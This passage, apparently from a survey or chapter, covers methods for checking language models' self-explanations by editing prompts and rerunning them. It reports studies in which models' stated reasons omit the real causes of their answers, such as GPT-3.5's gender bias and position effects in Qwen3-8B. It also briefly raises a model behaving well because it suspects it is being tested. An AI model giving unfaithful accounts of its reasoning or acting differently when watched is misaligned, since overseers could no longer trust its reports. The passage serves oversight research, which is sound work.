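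Yang and colleagues use a simpler repair, which they call local adaptation. They start with the network's scores, add the effects measured in $m$ random orders, and divide by $m$. With five orders, this barely improved on sampling alone (0.71 against 0.69).

The weighting may be part of the reason. The procedure gives the network's prediction the same weight as one random order, although the prediction is about as accurate as three. By the formula for $\lambda$, the prediction should get a weight of about 3/8 when combined with five orders, but it gets 1/6. The procedure also divides by $m$ instead of $m+1$, which makes the scores about 20% too large with five orders but doesn't affect their ranking.

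### Checking a self-explanation by rerunning

Nobody can average a sentence with a sampled score, but a sentence that names a cause makes a prediction that someone can test:

1. Ask the model why it gave its answer.
2. Extract the claimed cause and write down how the answer should change without it.
3. Edit the prompt to remove or change that cause and nothing else.
4. Run the original and edited prompts many times, each in a new conversation.
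5. Compare how often the behaviour occurs, with a range for sampling error.

The new conversations in step 4 matter because earlier context can change a model's answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) asked models to edit a question so that their own answer would change, then gave them the edited question. Their answers to the edited question depended heavily on whether the original answer and the editing instruction were still in the conversation.

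In one case from *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When the investigating agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

The drop is 87 percentage points (95% confidence interval 67 to 95, Newcombe's method), so chance can't explain it. The show was just as famous at the end of the list, so fame alone can't explain the choice either.

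Testing fame directly needs a different edit, such as putting an obscure show in first place. If the model chose that show in 27 of 30 responses, the drop would be 10 points, with a range from −3 to 26. Fame might then have a modest effect, but it couldn't be the main cause.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If a behaviour falls from 18 of 30 responses to 12 of 30, the drop is 20 points but the 95% range is −5 to 42 points, so the edit may have had no effect. With five runs per prompt, even a fall from 5 of 5 to 1 of 5 has a range of 19 to 96 points. Testing many causes also produces false alarms. Of 20 edits with no effect, about one will appear to matter at the 95% level.

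### What such checks have found

A check that covers only the causes in a model's explanation will miss any that the explanation omits. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

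Their full method therefore tests every part of a question. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as the people's income or what they were doing, and edits each one. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and measure how much the answers change. They then correlate the size of each concept's effect with how often the explanations mention it. To reduce sampling noise, they pool the data across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

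The table shows the average correlations for 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical exams, with 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and they are even wider for single questions, which often contain only a few concepts. The individual effects are more informative. In one medical case, Claude's answer depended most on the patient's mental state when she arrived at the hospital, which Claude never mentioned in its explanations. It almost always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

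Asking for more careful explanations doesn't necessarily help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models identify the important words before editing a text to change their own answer. The edits became smaller and more like human ones, but less faithful to the models' behaviour.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* moves the reruns into training. The observer states a probability $p$ that a behaviour will occur after an edit. The researchers estimate the real rate $r$ from sampled responses and reward the observer more when $(p-r)^2$ is smaller. This probability could serve the same purpose as the error estimate in *Selective Explanations*. A user could accept predictions near 0 or 1 and rerun the model for those in between. That would save runs only if the probabilities stayed accurate on unfamiliar prompts, so the user should also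 rerun a random sample of the confident predictions.

### Where reruns fall short

The result of a rerun depends on how the input is edited, and there are many ways to carry out an instruction such as "remove this character from the story." When Karvonen and colleagues had an agent redo their edits from short descriptions, about 10% of the results didn't replicate. A language model also classified about 10% of the edits as changing more than one thing. Hong and Roth likewise found that the measured benefit of explanations depends on how researchers construct the edited questions.

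A rerun can also miss a real cause. If a prompt contains the same hint twice, removing one copy may leave the output unchanged because the other copy is still there, so someone who suspects a duplicate needs to remove both together.

Some explanations can't be tested with a clean edit to the prompt. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. No single change to the prompt removes only that suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues argue that explanations are most valuable in cases like this, where no other method can check them. The best available evidence is how well the same explainer does on similar questions that reruns can settle.
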